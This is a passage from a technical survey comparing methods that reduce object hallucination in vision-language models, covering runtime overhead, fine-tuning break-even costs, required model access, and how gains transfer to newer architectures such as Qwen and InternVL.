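| LURE | 19.5% | 27.9% | 21.3% |
| Nullu | 15.2% | 21.4% | 15.6% |
| TTH | 14.3% | 20.3% | 15.2% |

LURE hardly helps LLaVA-1.5 here, lowering its score only from 20.4% to 19.5%, whereas in Zhong and colleagues' test it lowered the score from 49.0% to 19.8%. The final scores are almost the same, so the improvements differ because the starting scores did. When a revisor replaces most of a caption, its measured benefit can depend heavily on the captions it receives.

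Nullu comes within about a point of TTH on all three models, and its edited weights add no computation. The table does not show whether either method makes the models mention fewer real objects, since Tamjidi and colleagues report BLEU scores instead of coverage.

### Time per answer

The next table gives each method's running time as a multiple of ordinary decoding on LLaVA-1.5 7B, calculated from the published timings. The groups used different graphics cards and units, so only the multiples are comparable. Wu and colleagues, whose CAS method steers models towards and away from the image, measured 30 ms per token for ordinary decoding, 56 ms for VCD and 464 ms for OPERA.

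| Method | Zhong and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Tamjidi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 | – |
| OPERA | 2.5 | 9.3 | 15.6 | 8.0 |
| PAI | 1.04 | – | 1.9 | – |
| AGLA | 3.8 | – | – | – |
| LURE | 8.3 | – | – | – |
| SHIELD | – | 2.8 | – | – |
| HALC | – | – | – | 36 |
| TTH | – | – | – | 1.2 |
| CAS | – | – | 0.95 | – |

VCD's second run roughly doubles the time. Zhong and colleagues attribute their higher figure partly to preparing the altered image. OPERA's running time varies most because it sometimes goes back and chooses different words. In Wu and colleagues' test, the standard deviation of that time was 385 ms, almost as large as the mean. OPERA also needs more memory, 34.9 GB compared with 15.7 GB for the untreated model in Huang and colleagues' test.

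CAS appears faster than the untreated model although it does slightly more work, so differences of about 5% are probably measurement noise. TTH's figure of 1.2 is too favourable because Tamjidi and colleagues timed it with greedy decoding but obtained its CHAIR-S of 14.3% using beam search over three candidate texts.

The studies probably report different overheads for PAI because they timed different versions of it. Its attention boost takes almost no time, but its subtraction needs a second run, and Wu and colleagues count PAI among the two-run methods. Zhong and colleagues measured an overhead of only 4%, which suggests that they used the attention boost alone. The subtraction barely affects CHAIR-S on LLaVA, so leaving it out saves nearly half the time with little loss of accuracy.

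Other single-run methods fall in between. The contrastive method in *Spotlight and Shadow*, which compares layers within one run, takes 1.31 to 1.35 times as long as ordinary decoding.

The overhead can also depend on the model. In *Focus Matters*, Kim, Yoon and Kong (2026) tested AUE, an earlier method that finds unreliable image tokens by repeatedly adjusting each image. AUE took 2.3 times as long as the untreated model on LLaVA-1.5 7B but 18 times as long on InternVL2.5. Their own edit inside the image encoder added at most 6% overhead on any of four models. On LLaVA-1.5 7B, it lowered CHAIR-S from 45.0% to 30.8%, close to the 30.2% reached with AUE.

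Wu and colleagues count three to five sequential model calls in tool-based pipelines such as Woodpecker. If each call took as long as writing the caption, the whole process would take four to six times as long as captioning alone.

### Correcting only the suspicious answers

A method can need less computation on average if it intervenes only when it detects a problem. *MHSA* (Ding, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to recognise the attention patterns that accompany errors. When this network flags an answer, a second network alters the attention to the image and the LVLM computes its answer again.

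On 1,000 of POPE's COCO questions with Qwen2.5-VL 7B, MHSA's detector flagged 12.3%. The other questions took 115 ms on average, compared with 113 ms for the untreated model. Flagged questions took 486 ms on average, although half of them finished within 206 ms. The overall mean was 161 ms, 43% more than the untreated model. At these speeds, MHSA takes less time on average than doubling the length of every run, provided it flags less than about 30% of the questions.

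The timings cover only yes-or-no questions. The overhead could be different for captions, where the detector has to check each object word. MHSA also needs training, with about 83,000 attention records for Qwen2.5-VL on COCO. The published dimensions imply that the correcting network for LLaVA-1.5 has about 600 million parameters, more than LLaVA's image encoder, although Ding and colleagues call MHSA lightweight.

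MHSA raised accuracy on the COCO questions by 5.9 points. The published precision and recall imply that the model recognised 93% of the objects present, up from 78%. They also imply that it hallucinated more, in the strict sense of naming absent objects, because it wrongly accepted about 8% of them, up from 4%.

### When does fine-tuning pay for itself?

Fine-tuning takes a lot of work up front, but the tuned model needs no extra compute to generate an answer of the same length. RLHF-V needed only about 1,400 examples, but people had to correct them. AVES-DPO used 5,200 automatically corrected pairs, and LLaVA-RLHF used 122,000 examples.

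The point at which training becomes cheaper than a slower decoding method depends on the GPU time for the whole project. The following estimate assumes that preparing the data and training take 100 GPU-hours, that all GPU-hours cost the same, and that the model handles one caption at a time. If LLaVA writes five texts for each of AVES-DPO's pairs, at 2.59 seconds per text, writing them takes about 19 GPU-hours. The remaining 81 would have to cover the detectors, the larger LVLMs that check the pairs, discarded attempts and the training run.

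captions needed = 100 × 3,600 ÷ extra seconds per caption

The extra times for VCD, SHIELD and OPERA come from Huang and colleagues. Those for AdaIAT and LURE were calculated by applying Zhong and colleagues' multiples to the same untreated time of 2.59 seconds.

| Alternative to fine-tuning | Extra time per caption | Captions until fine-tuning is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| AdaIAT | 0.10 s | 3.6 million |
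| VCD | 2.30 s | 157,000 |
| SHIELD | 4.75 s | 76,000 |
| LURE | 19.0 s | 19,000 |
| OPERA | 21.4 s | 17,000 |

A service that writes 1,000 captions a day would recover the cost of fine-tuning in about five months compared with VCD, but would need ten years compared with AdaIAT. Fine-tuning therefore has to produce better answers to be worth choosing over a method that needs only one run, because it saves too little in running costs.

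The results are proportional to the number of GPU-hours used for training. The figure for VCD falls to about 16,000 captions with 10 GPU-hours and rises to 1.6 million with 1,000. Human work can cost more than the computing. If each of 1,400 corrections cost $2 and a GPU-hour cost $1, the corrections would cost as much as 2,800 GPU-hours and add 4.4 million captions to the VCD figure.

Short answers also delay the break-even point. At the speed Ding and colleagues measured, doubling the time for a yes-or-no question adds about 0.11 seconds, so it would take about 3.2 million questions to recover 100 GPU-hours. Processing many requests together delays the break-even point further because each request uses less GPU time. A developer who switches to a new LVLM before then has to repeat the training.

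The calculation doesn't account for differences in how well the methods work. VCD does little better than greedy decoding on LLaVA-1.5's captions, so a developer who wants much less hallucination may prefer fine-tuning even for far fewer than 157,000 captions.

Some training-free methods also need a little setup. CAS needs about a hundred examples to calculate its steering vectors, which takes minutes. It also needs a search for the right direction and strength for each model.

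### What access each method needs

Many users can reach a model only through an API that accepts an image and a prompt and returns text, which rules out most of the methods.

| Required access | Methods |
|---|---|
| Image, prompt and finished answer | Woodpecker |
| Logits at every step and control over the next token | VCD, ICD, MARINE, DeGF, TTH |
| Attention or activations during generation | OPERA, PAI, AdaIAT, SID, steering vectors, CLOSE, MHSA |
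| Weights | Nullu, MPD, fine-tuning |

Woodpecker's results on GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 show that an external verifier can work with closed models. LURE also edits finished text, but it needs the original model's token probabilities too, which an API would have to supply.

TTH needs only the scores of the ten most probable tokens, so it is less demanding than the other methods in its row. An API that returned these scores could in principle support TTH, but the system would have to send a new request for every token. Customers can fine-tune a closed model only if the company that runs it offers this as a service, and they may not be able to choose the training method.

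### Do the gains add up?

Kim and colleagues combined their encoder edit with four other training-free methods, apparently on LLaVA-1.5 7B. In the encoder's middle layers, the edit replaces the content passed on by the quarter of image tokens that receive the least attention with the average for the image. "Devils" is the attention method from *Devils in Middle Layers*.

| Other method | CHAIR-I without the edit | CHAIR-I with the edit |
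|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 9.6% |
| OPERA | 13.5% | 10.6% |
| VCD | 14.9% | 12.9% |
| PAI | 9.6% | 7.5% |
| Devils | 7.9% | 5.9% |

PAI and the edit each lowered CHAIR-I by 3.7 points alone and by 5.8 points together, about four-fifths of the sum of their separate reductions. Combining Devils with the edit gave a similar proportion. OPERA and VCD did not help by themselves, and adding either one to the edit gave a worse result than the edit alone. Adding the edit to any of these four methods also lowered that method's F1 on POPE's popular questions by 0.5 to 1.4 points.

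SHIELD combines three parts, and the slowest one lowered CHAIR-S the least. The contrastive run and its plausibility constraint lowered it from 48.8% to 46.4%. Reweighting the image vectors then brought it to 40.4%, and subtracting the encoder's average response to random noise brought it to 36.6%. Used separately, the contrastive part added 4.7 seconds per caption, the reweighting 2.05 seconds and the noise subtraction 0.04 seconds. The reductions might have been different if Huang and colleagues had added the parts in another order.

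Neither set of experiments includes a fine-tuned model or a detector. Adding a detector to a fine-tuned model could be more useful than adding another decoding method, because the detector can recognise objects that the LVLM misreads. The gain would probably be smaller than on a model without fine-tuning, since fine-tuning would already have removed many of the errors the detector would catch.

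## Whether gains carry over to other architectures

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023. Whether a method is useful on a newer LVLM depends on three things that are easy to confuse:

- whether the recipe works there at all, once someone has tuned it for the new model
- whether the old settings work without new tuning
- whether the gain stays as large on a stronger model

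### How the models differ

| Model | Connector | Image resolution | Image tokens for the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | small network (projection) | fixed, 336 × 336 pixels | 576 |
| InstructBLIP | Q-Former | fixed, 224 × 224 | 32 |
| Qwen-VL (2023) | cross-attention with learned queries | fixed, 448 × 448 | 256 |
| Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL | small network that merges neighbouring patches | varies with the image | about one per 28 × 28 pixels |
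| InternVL2 to InternVL3 | small network that merges neighbouring patches | tiles of 448 × 448 | 256 per tile |

A 640 × 480 pixel photograph takes up about 390 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL, but 3,328 in InternVL if it is split into 12 tiles and a thumbnail is added. A method that raises the attention score of every image token can therefore have very different total effects on two models. This is probably one reason why PAI needed a weaker boost on MiniGPT-4, which uses 32 tokens per image.

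The connector also affects whether gains carry over. Each output of a Q-Former can draw on the whole image, so a method that assigns tokens to image regions does not apply directly. InstructBLIP's Q-Former also reads the instruction, which may be why ICD raised that model's POPE scores but made it favour absent objects in *CONCOR*. *Hallucination-Aware Intermediate Representation Edit in Large Vision-Language Models* (Suo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used noised images to train a small add-on network, HIRE. It applied 999 steps of noise for LLaVA-1.5 but 600 for InstructBLIP, because heavier noise could damage the features its Q-Former extracts.

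The newer models were also trained on far more examples than LLaVA-1.5, which used about 1.2 million. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 had a final stage of preference training, which may already have removed some of the errors that these methods target.

Some reported incompatibilities may be due to software rather than architecture. *SAKED* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) states that OPERA cannot run on Qwen2.5-VL or InternVL3 because of architectural constraints. But the Kestrel paper reports OPERA results for Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, and *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (Song, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports them for Qwen2-VL and InternVL2.

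### Choosing heads and layers again

Attention-steerable contrastive decoding (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2026, *ASCD*) depends on a list of attention heads. Like VCD, it makes two runs and subtracts one from the other, but it changes the attention in both. The first run strengthens the heads that concentrate most on text, to bring out the visual content. The second weakens attention to the few image tokens that receive the most.

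To find the text-heavy heads, researchers had each model describe 500 images. For each image, they recorded the 32 heads with the highest ratio of text attention to image attention, then kept the heads that appeared most often. On LLaVA-1.5, using other images or longer captions barely changed the result, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence (0 for identical distributions) of at most about 0.03. Between LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and a smaller model, Phi2-SigLIP, the divergence was about 0.6. Within each model, the same heads stayed text-heavy even on chest X-rays. One model's list is therefore unlikely to suit another, but a user only has to make the list once per model and doesn't need labels.

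Kim and colleagues edit the image encoder and use a rule to choose which layers to edit. For each layer, they divide the highest attention weight by the entropy of the attention, which gives a high value when attention concentrates on a few tokens. The edit starts at the first layer where this value rises unusually fast compared with the first quarter of the network, and it covers 30% of the layers. The rule selects layers 11 to 17 of 24 for LLaVA-1.5, 9 to 15 of 24 for InternVL2.5, and 17 to 26 of 32 for Qwen2.5-VL. In all three models, the edit replaces the content of 25% of the image tokens. Because the rule doesn't use hallucination scores, it is a good test of whether a method can move to a new model without tuning.

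| Model | CHAIR-S | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 45.0% → 30.8% | 74.2 → 74.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 41.0% → 32.2% | 75.3 → 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 31.4% → 29.8% | 75.5 → 75.9 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 28.6% → 27.8% | 76.3 → 76.3 |

The change on InternVL2.5 is four captions out of 500. Part of the shortfall comes from the settings. Widening the range by one layer at each end lowered Qwen2.5-VL's CHAIR-S to 26.0% and raised its F1 to 76.7, but made both scores worse on LLaVA-1.5 7B. Replacing 35% of the tokens lowered InternVL2.5's CHAIR-S to 26.0% with almost no change in F1, but lowered LLaVA's F1 by nearly four points. Kim and colleagues found these better settings on the test images, which exaggerates their benefit. The better settings still cut CHAIR-S by only 17% on Qwen2.5-VL and 9% on InternVL2.5, whereas the default settings cut it by 32% on LLaVA.

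SAKED compares layers at every word instead of relying on a fixed choice. It scores each candidate layer on three kinds of stability: whether its heads attend to the same parts of the image, whether its predicted words match those of the layer below, and whether it attends to the same regions as for the previous word. It then subtracts the logits of the least stable layer from those of the most stable one and uses the result to adjust the model's normal probabilities.

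The weights of the three scores still have to suit the model. With equal weights, CHAIR-S (lower is better) was 39.6% on LLaVA-1.5 and 30.4% on InternVL3. Halving the weight for the previous word lowered it to 28.0% on InternVL3 but raised it to 41.6% on LLaVA-1.5.

### Choosing strengths again

The questions used to calculate a steering vector can be reused on another model, but the vector itself cannot, because the same position in two models' activations does not have the same meaning. When Yin, Chen and colleagues cut their set of questions to a quarter of its size in tests on LLaVA-1.5, the results hardly changed. A set from a different benchmark with similarly varied questions worked about as well, but one with only questions about the presence of objects lowered the colour score on MME from 173 to 153.

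The vector strengths are harder to carry over. Yin, Chen and colleagues searched 726 combinations, with 11 strengths for each of two vectors and six options for the number of heads. On Qwen-VL, F1 on POPE rose with strength up to a point and then collapsed. Their results on other models therefore show that the method can work there, but not that strengths chosen for one model suit another.

Song and colleagues' method has a similar cliff. It uses a segmentation model to divide the image into categories such as sofa, dog and floor, then measures how widely each attention head spreads its attention over them:

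entropy = −(sum of p × ln p over the categories) ÷ ln(number of categories)

new score = old score + λ × entropy × average strength of that position across heads

With four categories, a head that gives the sofa 97% of its image attention and the other three 1% each has an entropy of 0.12, while a head that divides its attention evenly has an entropy of 1. If λ is 0.5 and the average strength at a position is 4, the first head's score rises by 0.24 and the second's by 2. The larger increase is meant to pull unfocused heads towards the regions that the heads attend to in common.

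However, the added amount is never negative, so the method also raises attention to the image as a whole, much as PAI does. That would explain why the two respond so similarly to changes in strength on LLaVA-1.5. Raising λ from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered CHAIR-S from 24.2% to 2.6% and recall from 68.2% to 37.8%, because the model named far fewer objects. The default of 0.5 is therefore close to the value at which the method fails on LLaVA, and that value is unknown for other models.

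PAI's gains have not carried over to every model tested. Song and colleagues found that PAI lowered CHAIR-S from 31.6% to 26.2% on Qwen2-VL and from 33.8% to 27.6% on InternVL2. In tests by SAVAA's developers, however, it increased hallucination on LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen3-VL-8B. The reversal could be due to differences between the models or to different boost strengths.

Fixed thresholds have the same difficulty, which *CLOSE* avoids by using ranks.

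### Smaller gains on newer models

The next table shows the relative reduction in CHAIR-S, so a fall from 50% to 40% counts as a 20% reduction. Only comparisons within a row are safe, because untreated Qwen2.5-VL scored between 31.2% and 47.4% in four of these studies, even though all four used greedy decoding.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | Qwen | InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors | 40% | 16% | 9% (Qwen2.5-VL) | 7% (InternVL3) |
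| Encoder edit | 32% | 21% | 5% (Qwen2.5-VL) | 3% (InternVL2.5) |
| Segmentation entropy | 49% | 46% | 31% (Qwen2-VL) | 32% (InternVL2) |
| ASCD | 33% | 36% | 22% (Qwen2.5-VL) | – |
| SAKED | 20% | – | 20% (Qwen2.5-VL) | 4% (InternVL3) |
| HIRE | 41% | 32% | 23% (Qwen2.5-VL 3B) | – |

Every method reduced hallucination on every model in the table, so the gains carry over. But only SAKED kept its full effect on a Qwen model, and no method did on InternVL. ASCD also lowered CHAIR-S by 31% on LLaVA-NeXT and by 25% on Phi2-SigLIP.

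The obvious explanation is that newer models have fewer errors left to remove. It does not fit the steering results well:

| Model | CHAIR-S | MME, four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 51.0% → 30.8% | 605 → 660 |
| Mantis | 44.6% → 34.8% | 653 → 668 |
| Idefics3 | 49.9% → 45.2% | 665 → 678 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 47.4% → 43.2% | 698 → 718 |
| InternVL3 | 28.4% → 26.4% | 698 → 713 |

Idefics3 and Qwen2.5-VL started with CHAIR-S scores almost as high as LLaVA-1.5's, but steering reduced them by less than a quarter of the percentage it did for LLaVA. On MME, where the maximum score is 800, limited room for improvement explains more of the difference in gains. Steering recovered 28% of the points LLaVA was missing and 20% for Qwen2.5-VL. LLaVA's MME baseline here is higher than the 565 in the main results because it comes from greedy decoding.

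A gain can also shrink between models with the same architecture. Kim and colleagues' edit lowered CHAIR-S by 14.2 points on LLaVA-1.5 7B but by 8.8 on the 13B model. Both models use the same frozen CLIP encoder, and the edit changes its output identically in both, so the difference must arise in the connector or the decoder.

CHAIR may understate the benefit on newer models. *CLOSE* reports a CHAIR-S of 57.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B, but a check of the images confirmed a hallucination in only 10.8% of its captions. Removing every confirmed hallucination and changing nothing else could therefore lower CHAIR-S by at most 10.8 points, or 19%. If Qwen2.5-VL's scores include as many false alarms, a 9% reduction could be nearly half of what was possible. Word-matching errors, which cause some of these false alarms, are far rarer in LLaVA-1.5's captions.

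On AMBER, which has a wider vocabulary, SAKED's gain did not shrink. The method reduced the share of responses with a hallucination by 11% on LLaVA-1.5 (from 22.4% to 20.0%), by 11% on Qwen2.5-VL (from 16.1% to 14.4%) and by 24% on InternVL3 (from 14.5% to 11.0%).

The larger gains are also uncertain because they are reported without coverage, the share of real objects that a caption mentions. Song and colleagues' method lowered LLaVA-1.5's recall from 78.1% to 68.2%, but F1 fell only from 77.0 to 76.6 because precision rose. For Qwen2-VL and InternVL2, F1 also fell by less than a point, but they don't report recall, so those captions may also have lost many real objects. HIRE has the clearest result on a newer model. It lowered the AMBER hallucination rate of Qwen2.5-VL 3B from 46.6% to 36.8%, while coverage rose slightly, from 59.9% to 60.3%.

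Some methods make hallucination worse on newer models. Wang, Aniri and colleagues found that, with greedy decoding, VCD raised CHAIR-S from 31.6% to 37.2% on LLaVA-NeXT and from 29.0% to 39.4% on Phi2-SigLIP. Song and colleagues measured rises of three to four points on Qwen2-VL and InternVL2. Li, Kong and colleagues found that DeCo and SAVER, two methods that draw on earlier layers, lowered CHAIR-S on LLaVA-1.5 but raised it slightly on InternVL3. On POPE, plain greedy decoding gave InternVL3 a higher F1 than any of the methods they tried, including their own.

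### Preference data from another model

Fine-tuned weights are specific to one model, but the data used to train them could also train another. Wang, Zhou and colleagues used mDPO to train both Bunny and LLaVA-1.5 on the same 10,000 preference pairs, and the AMBER hallucination rate fell by 42% on Bunny and 29% on LLaVA-1.5.

The experiments on AVES-DPO suggest that pairs in a model's own words may still work better. A cleaner test would be to train a model on verified pairs from another model and compare the result with training the same model on its own verified pairs. Until such a test shows otherwise, a developer who changes models should expect to regenerate the pairs.

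Preference training also seems to achieve less on a newer model. SARGO's developers tested mDPO and OPA-DPO on Qwen3-VL-8B, and the table compares their results with the original ones for LLaVA-1.5 7B.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5 7B, CHAIR-S | Qwen3-VL-8B, CHAIR-S |
|---|---|---|
| mDPO | 54.7% → 35.7% (−35%) | 54.7% → 48.3% (−12%) |
| OPA-DPO | 55.7% → 13.0% (−77%) | 54.7% → 45.7% (−16%) |

The starting scores are almost the same, so a lower baseline cannot explain the gap. False alarms in CHAIR could explain much of it. Tuning may also contribute, since a competitor's version of a method is often less well tuned than the original. SARGO lowered CHAIR-S on this model by 19 points, although removing every confirmed hallucination would lower it by only 10.8. Its reward closely resembles CHAIR, so the training probably also removed harmless wording that the CHAIR script miscounts as hallucination.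 These results are all for Qwen3-VL, so they do not show how much InternVL would gain.

HIRE falls between training-free methods and fine-tuning because it trains an add-on of about 50 million parameters but leaves the LVLM unchanged. One part of the add-on edits activations, and another selects the words that need the edit. The add-on has to be retrained for each new model, using 2,000 images for the first part and 8,000 for the second. The choice of images matters little. LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S on COCO was 30.6% when the add-on was trained on another image collection, Visual Genome, and 30.2% when it was trained on COCO.

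### Verifiers and models that match them

An external verifier needs no access to the LVLM's layers, so it moves to a new architecture more easily than the other methods. Its gain depends on how much better the verifier is than the model. Woodpecker's results on random POPE questions fit this pattern. MiniGPT-4, the least accurate of the four models tested, gained 31 points, while LLaVA, the most accurate, gained less than 2.

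If a verifier's answer always replaces the model's, the gain falls to zero when the two are equally accurate. The verifier can still help if it makes different mistakes. If each answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about one question and they will disagree on about 18, with each right on nine. Always using the verifier's answer leaves accuracy at 90%, while choosing the correct answer every time they disagree would raise it to 99%. As LVLMs improve, more of a verifier's value therefore depends on deciding when to overrule the model.

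Better tools can delay this point. Kestrel, which uses the newer SAM3, still added about three points on both Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5.

### Closed models and models that reason first

Evidence on closed frontier models is limited because outsiders can test little on them beyond prompts and external verifiers. When Zhao, Yu and colleagues tested Woodpecker in 2026, CHAIR-S fell by four points on GPT-5.5 and by two on Claude Haiku 4.5. Changes that small are hard to interpret if CHAIR produces as many false alarms on closed models' captions as on Qwen3-VL-8B's.

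None of the training-free methods in this section was developed for models that write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the models in the tables above answer directly. It is therefore unclear whether the gains would carry over to reasoning models. Reasoning could help, since models often reject a hallucinated object when they consider it separately. But it also puts more text between the image and the answer, and CRoPS found that the image affects the next word less as the text grows longer.

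Some settings would clearly need to change. The weight of CRoPS's second subtraction grows exponentially with the length of the text. If it is 1 at token 500, it reaches 15 at token 2,000, which could overwhelm the model's normal predictions unless the weight is capped. *CLOSE* could break a correct argument by deleting an object's name, because a reasoning model may name an object only to rule it out ("this could be a fork, but the end is rounded"). A verifier that checks only the final answer would avoid that problem, but it could not identify which step of the reasoning had gone wrong.
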